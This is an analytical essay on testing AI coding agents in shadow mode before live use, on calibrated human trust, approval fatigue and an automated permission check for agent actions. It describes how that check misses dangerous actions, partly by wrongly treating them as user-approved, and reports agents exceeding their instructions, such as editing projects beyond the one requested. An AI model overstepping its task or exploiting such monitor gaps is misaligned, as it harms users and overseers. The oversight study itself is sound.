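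The shop should therefore rely more on limiting damage than on automated review. It could let the agent merge only the smallest releases, such as from version 4.2.1 to 4.2.2, and only if they require no change to the shop's own code. A person would still approve updates to packages that handle payments. The agent could also wait a week after each ordinary release, so that other users can report faults, and send each update to a small share of customers first. Urgent security fixes can't wait a week, so a developer should handle those.

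### The cost of waiting

Some managers will object that a shadow trial takes too long and that the company pays for work it doesn't use. At five hours of sampled reviews a week, a 15-week trial takes 75 hours of reviewers' time, and the company also pays for the model and the sandbox. Microsoft's early adopters appear to have raised their output by 24%. If a live agent did the same, the company would lose about a month's worth of merged pull requests for every four months of delay.

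The model may also be out of date before the trial ends. The best review score in Yang and colleagues' benchmark rose by 24 percentage points between February and July 2026, so a company that started a 15-week trial in February would have finished with results for a model that newer ones had surpassed. Companies also change tools for other reasons. Shortly after Murphy-Hill and colleagues stopped collecting data, Microsoft announced that most of its engineers would lose their Claude Code licences in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. A team there with four months of Claude Code results would have had to start again.

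These are good reasons to keep a shadow stage short, but weaker reasons to skip it. The gain at Microsoft came from agents supervised by engineers, which a company can use while it tests another agent in shadow mode. The trial delays only the additional benefit of unsupervised work, which none of these studies measured. Seventy-five hours is also worth spending if the trial prevents one serious fault at the checkout, though a shop whose agent only corrects spelling in documentation could reasonably decide otherwise.

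Rapid model changes are a reason to test. Yang and colleagues found that some switches to a better model brought regressions of up to 8.9%, meaning bugs that the old model caught and the new one missed. Switching can also raise costs sharply, as it did in one of their set-ups, where Claude Opus 5 started about nine helper agents per review and its predecessor had almost never used any. A company that switched models in a live workflow without a trial would discover such an increase only after being billed.

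After the first promotion, the shop can also avoid most of the delay by keeping the approved agent live while the new model runs in shadow on the same updates, much as GitHub's Scientist runs new code beside old. Developers don't have to repeat any work, because the new agent's patches are compared with the live agent's reviewed pull requests. A reviewer reads both patches where they differ, plus a random sample of the matching ones in case both agents made the same mistake. The shop keeps benefiting from the old agent until the new one is approved or the provider withdraws the old model, so it should start the trial as soon as a replacement appears.

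## Does the staged approach lead people to trust agents as much as they should?

Even when a shadow trial accurately records an agent's performance, people can trust the agent too much or too little. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, a person's readiness to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, the properties that justify relying on it. Developers may trust an agent that keeps making mistakes, or refuse to trust a good one because they can't see how it works.

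### Calibrated trust and its two errors

The usual definitions of trust and reliance come from Lee and See's (2004) review of automation research, *Trust in automation*. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be let down. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. A developer can trust an agent and still fix a bug herself because explaining it would take longer, or rely on an agent she doubts because a release is due.

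Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, rather than exceeding it (overtrust) or falling short of it (distrust). Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew didn't intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite error by rejecting automated controllers, and lost the potential benefits.

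Both errors could happen at the online shop. Suppose the agent fixes the discount bug but removes the employees' second discount. A developer who has watched it fix 20 small bugs approves the patch without thinking about employees. On a later ticket, the agent correctly makes the server ignore repeated payment requests. Because of the earlier mistake, she discards the patch and spends an afternoon writing much the same code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same errors among reviewers of agents' pull requests, who may approve plausible code without enough scrutiny or reject useful code despite good evidence for it.

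Developers can trust an agent the right amount on average and still accept bad patches or reject good ones. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 80 are good, and four developers each decide which to accept.

| Developer | Patches accepted | Bad patches accepted | Good patches refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 80 | 16 | 16 |
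| Reads carefully | 80 | 5 | 5 |

The last two developers both accept 80% of the patches, which matches the agent's success rate, but one makes 32 errors and the other ten. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. They also discuss functional specificity, which means trusting a system for some functions and not others. The shop's developers need both, since the agent may be excellent at documentation and poor at payment code.

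### What a shadow stage could teach

The best argument for shadow mode is that people can see the agent fail without suffering the consequences. A developer who notices that an unmerged patch removes the employee discount learns the same lesson as one who finds out when colleagues complain after the merge.

Feedback of this kind seems to matter a great deal. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people gave an answer, received a language model's advice and could then change their answer. Without feedback on the correct answers, they did not significantly adjust their reliance to the model's ability. By the final trials without feedback, the models changed the minds of unsure participants 89% of the time and confident ones 44%. When confident participants learned that a model was consistently unhelpful, they followed it only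 21% of the time, which was not significantly more than chance.

These experiments did not involve code, but they suggest that a shadow trial will teach developers how much to trust an agent only if they find out which patches were right. They also suggest that developers are most at risk of trusting an agent too much when they work in code they don't know. In one experiment, participants who were unsure of their own answers still followed an unhelpful model 61% of the time.

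A developer who writes her own fix first is better prepared to judge the agent's. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied too much on AI less often when they had to work on the task before seeing the AI's answer, though this took more effort. In a paired shadow run, the developer has already made that effort as part of her job.

A developer's own fix can also mislead her if the agent makes the same mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from two AI systems. They missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, but the share rose to 64.5% when one system had confirmed a team's wrong answer. A developer whose fix matches the agent's may likewise stop looking for faults. Skill at the quiz didn't predict skill at using the AI, and some strong teams relied on it too little,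 so a company's best programmer may not be its best judge of the agent.

A limited search found no controlled study of whether a shadow stage helps people trust agents as much as they should. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically test whether trust is appropriate by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it. A study of shadow mode could give some developers a good agent and others a poor one, and start half of each group in shadow mode. If the shadow stage worked, the difference in how much developers relied on the good and poor agents in live work would be larger among those who had started in shadow mode.

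### How a shadow stage could mislead

Lee and See's definition of trust includes the possibility of being let down, which shadow mode mostly removes. Nobody depends on the agent's patches, so developers form beliefs about the agent without having to act on them. An engineer may sincerely say she would merge a patch, then hesitate when her name is on the change. She may also read patches less carefully because mistakes in them do no harm, and keep that habit after the agent goes live.

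Luck can distort personal experience too. Suppose 10% of the agent's patches are faulty and ten developers each read 20 of them. The chance that a given developer sees no faulty patches is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so on average about one of the ten would see none. That developer would probably be the agent's strongest supporter, and easy tickets early in the trial would create more supporters like her.

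A manager's dashboard solves this problem by pooling all 200 readings, but it leaves out what the readers noticed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, warns that a record of accept and reject decisions can't distinguish an approved result from a rubber-stamped one. The two developers in the table who accepted 80 patches would look identical on the dashboard. To tell them apart, the shop must record each developer's decision and, later, whether the patch was good. In shadow mode, it can do this safely by asking for each decision before revealing the test results.

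### What developers let agents do

The best recent evidence on how people give an agent more freedom comes from Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permission requests, in which an agent asks to run a command, change a file or use an outside resource.

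Most respondents made sensible distinctions, which is roughly what functional specificity looks like in practice. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read access than other permissions, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear limits. When deletion was involved, 69.2% were less willing, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent sensitive data.

Their attention was less reliable. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third of them said they had become less careful over time. Two interviewees described paying less attention without having learned anything new about the agent's reliability. One said the agent kept asking for similar permissions, "So after that, I stopped caring". The other stopped reviewing altogether when he had three hours to deliver something.

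Being in a controlled environment also made 82.2% of respondents more willing to grant permission, and three interviewees said they paid less attention in a sandbox. That is reasonable as long as the sandbox contains the agent. But a shadow trial takes place entirely inside a sandbox, so the approvals it collects are poor evidence of what the same people would allow in production.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or deadline pressure. They also describe agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. Permissions only limit what an agent can reach, so a team still has to judge whether the agent did the task it was given.

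The respondents described their own behaviour and volunteered through professional contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Some respondents probably described themselves too favourably. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain their answers, described partial understanding or none.

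### How habits change with experience

Anthropic has usage data from Claude Code, which avoids the problem of self-reporting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The share of turns in which people interrupted the agent also rose, from about 5% among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

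Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners check every action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users may be supervising just as well and directing their attention better.

The data fit that explanation but don't prove it. Interruptions are a weak measure of supervision, since 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually keen, and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic notes that new users begin with manual approval switched on, so part of the change may come from people changing the settings to match their preferences.

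Anthropic also argues that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle. Among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If Anthropic is right, distrust is at least as common as overtrust. But an agent's ability to finish long tasks doesn't show how often it does harm along the way, and Anthropic benefits when customers use its agent more.

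### Approval fatigue and auto mode

Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many requests that they stop considering them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites approval fatigue as the reason for a feature that replaces most permission requests with an automated check. Users were accepting 93% of requests at the time and 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

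A careful person will approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

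Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person had approved and allowed only six that a person had stopped.

The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check. For riskier actions, such as most commands and web requests, a language model first does a quick check that errs towards flagging them. A second, slower step examines the flagged actions. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the first step wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask a person.

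The second step also let more dangerous actions through. The full check missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as approved by the user, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. Software can evidently make the mistake that Salerno and colleagues warn about.

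The experiment is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands when they approve actions one at a time, but weaker evidence of how many a developer would miss at work, because the testers had no codebase of their own to protect. The comparison also comes from Anthropic, which sells the product. Anthropic found fewer serious unrequested harms in auto mode sessions than in manually approved ones (2.4% against 6.3%), but it looked only at sessions its safety systems had already flagged, and different kinds of user may choose each mode. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

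In a staged rollout, requiring a developer to approve every action may therefore be a much weaker safeguard than it sounds. People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that people are reading the plans. A team with limited attention would do better to have developers review plans and finished patches, and let the sandbox and automated checks handle individual commands.

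### What trust should rest on

Researchers disagree about what should justify trust in a coding agent. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* that the evidence has to fit how people rely on the agent. If a developer reads a patch that makes a failing test pass, she mainly needs it to be correct and to suit the surrounding code, because she can catch problems before accepting it. If the agent commits the same patch without review, the team also needs to know how consistently the agent behaves and how much damage an unnoticed error would do.

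This is a useful objection to promoting an agent on its shadow record alone. The record shows whether the patches were correct and suited the codebase. If the agent tried each ticket only once, the record shows little about consistency, which the shop can measure only by running some tickets several times. It also contains no direct evidence about damage, since nothing reached a customer. However, the framework is conceptual, and V and colleagues haven't tested whether teams that use it make better decisions.

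Aleti and colleagues propose "evidence-centric inspection" because agents produce more than anyone can read. Developers would examine selected evidence that a result deserves to be relied on, instead of reading all the code. This evidence includes how the result meets the requirements, which assumptions the agent made and where it was uncertain. For the discount bug, a short note such as "assumes no customer may combine discounts" would help a reviewer more than 200 lines of correct-looking code.

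But the agent may write that note itself. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right. Anthropic's engineers removed the agent's messages from the input to their automated check so that the agent couldn't argue for a dangerous action. The check performed worse when they put the messages and tool results back. People don't always read such material anyway. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning.

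Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic AI Software Engineer* that people trust a colleague's code partly because the colleague can answer questions and take the blame, so an agent's code needs more technical evidence to make up for this. They would get that evidence from analysis tools. The agent could generate tests along with its code, and work out what each function is supposed to do so that people can check the change against that intention. For stronger assurance, it could write a mathematical proof of correctness that a separate program checks. Filters would block malicious input and vulnerable code.

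A program that checks a proof is harder to fool than a tired reviewer. But a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, so it wouldn't protect the employee discount if the specification left it out. The shop could reasonably combine the two proposals by having tools produce most of the evidence that Aleti and colleagues want reviewers to see, and treating the agent's explanation as a claim to check.

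### Why experienced developers hold back

Roychoudhury and colleagues considered developers' lack of trust the main barrier to adopting AI software engineers. But Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, defends their reluctance in *Why are good developers so wary of agentic development?* She was surprised that developers who usually try new methods first hesitated to hand all the coding to agents.

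She accepts that some of these developers enjoy writing code or fear for their jobs, but thinks they hesitate mainly because they know how far a program that runs is from one that works safely in production. They want to know what happens when something fails, and whether another team could maintain the software later. People built nearly all of today's production systems by hand, so nobody has long experience with systems built by agents. These developers do use coding assistants, and hesitate only to let agents do all the work unsupervised.

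Laycock describes a week in which a Thoughtworks team built an airline application without writing any code themselves. They estimated they spent two-thirds of their time working out the design at a whiteboard and a third improving the tests and other checks around the agents. By the end, the application was about 80% complete and ran, but the automated build often failed. She worries that people stop noticing a warning that is always on, which is much the same problem as approval fatigue.

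One week-long experiment without a comparison team can't show that agents caused the failing builds, and Laycock herself suggests several possible causes, but her argument doesn't depend on the experiment. Lee and See define distrust as trusting a system less than its abilities deserve. Nobody yet knows what agents' abilities are in long-term maintenance, so caution there is sensible. A developer who keeps refusing an agent's documentation fixes after hundreds of good ones, however, is showing distrust. A shadow trial can show whether the documentation fixes are reliable, but not whether another team will be able to maintain the agent's code in three years.

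### Whose trust does the trial build?

V and colleagues distinguish a developer's trust in an agent from an organisation's, and a shadow trial may build one without the other. Developers who compare the agent's patches with their own learn its weaknesses, such as a habit of changing too many files, while their manager sees a success rate and a cost. If the manager decides whether to promote the agent, the organisation may go ahead despite developers' objections that the figures didn't show. If each developer decides, as at Zup, how much freedom the agent gets depends on who is using it.

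The security team needs yet another kind of evidence. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) argues that developers trust coding assistants highly despite having little evidence of how well they handle security. It cites an experiment in which developers often accepted insecure suggestions, such as using the outdated MD5 hash. A patch that stores passwords this way could pass every test and meet the ticket's requirements, so a reviewer who checks only whether the bug is gone would count it as a success. The security team has to add its own checks to the trial, or the results won't show whether the agent's code is secure.

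Security teams also need to know how developers use the agent after promotion. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests. A team that approved the agent because a person confirms each command may be relying on a safeguard that a developer has switched off. Administrators can set an organisation-wide default mode, but the team should also check the logs to see which mode people use.
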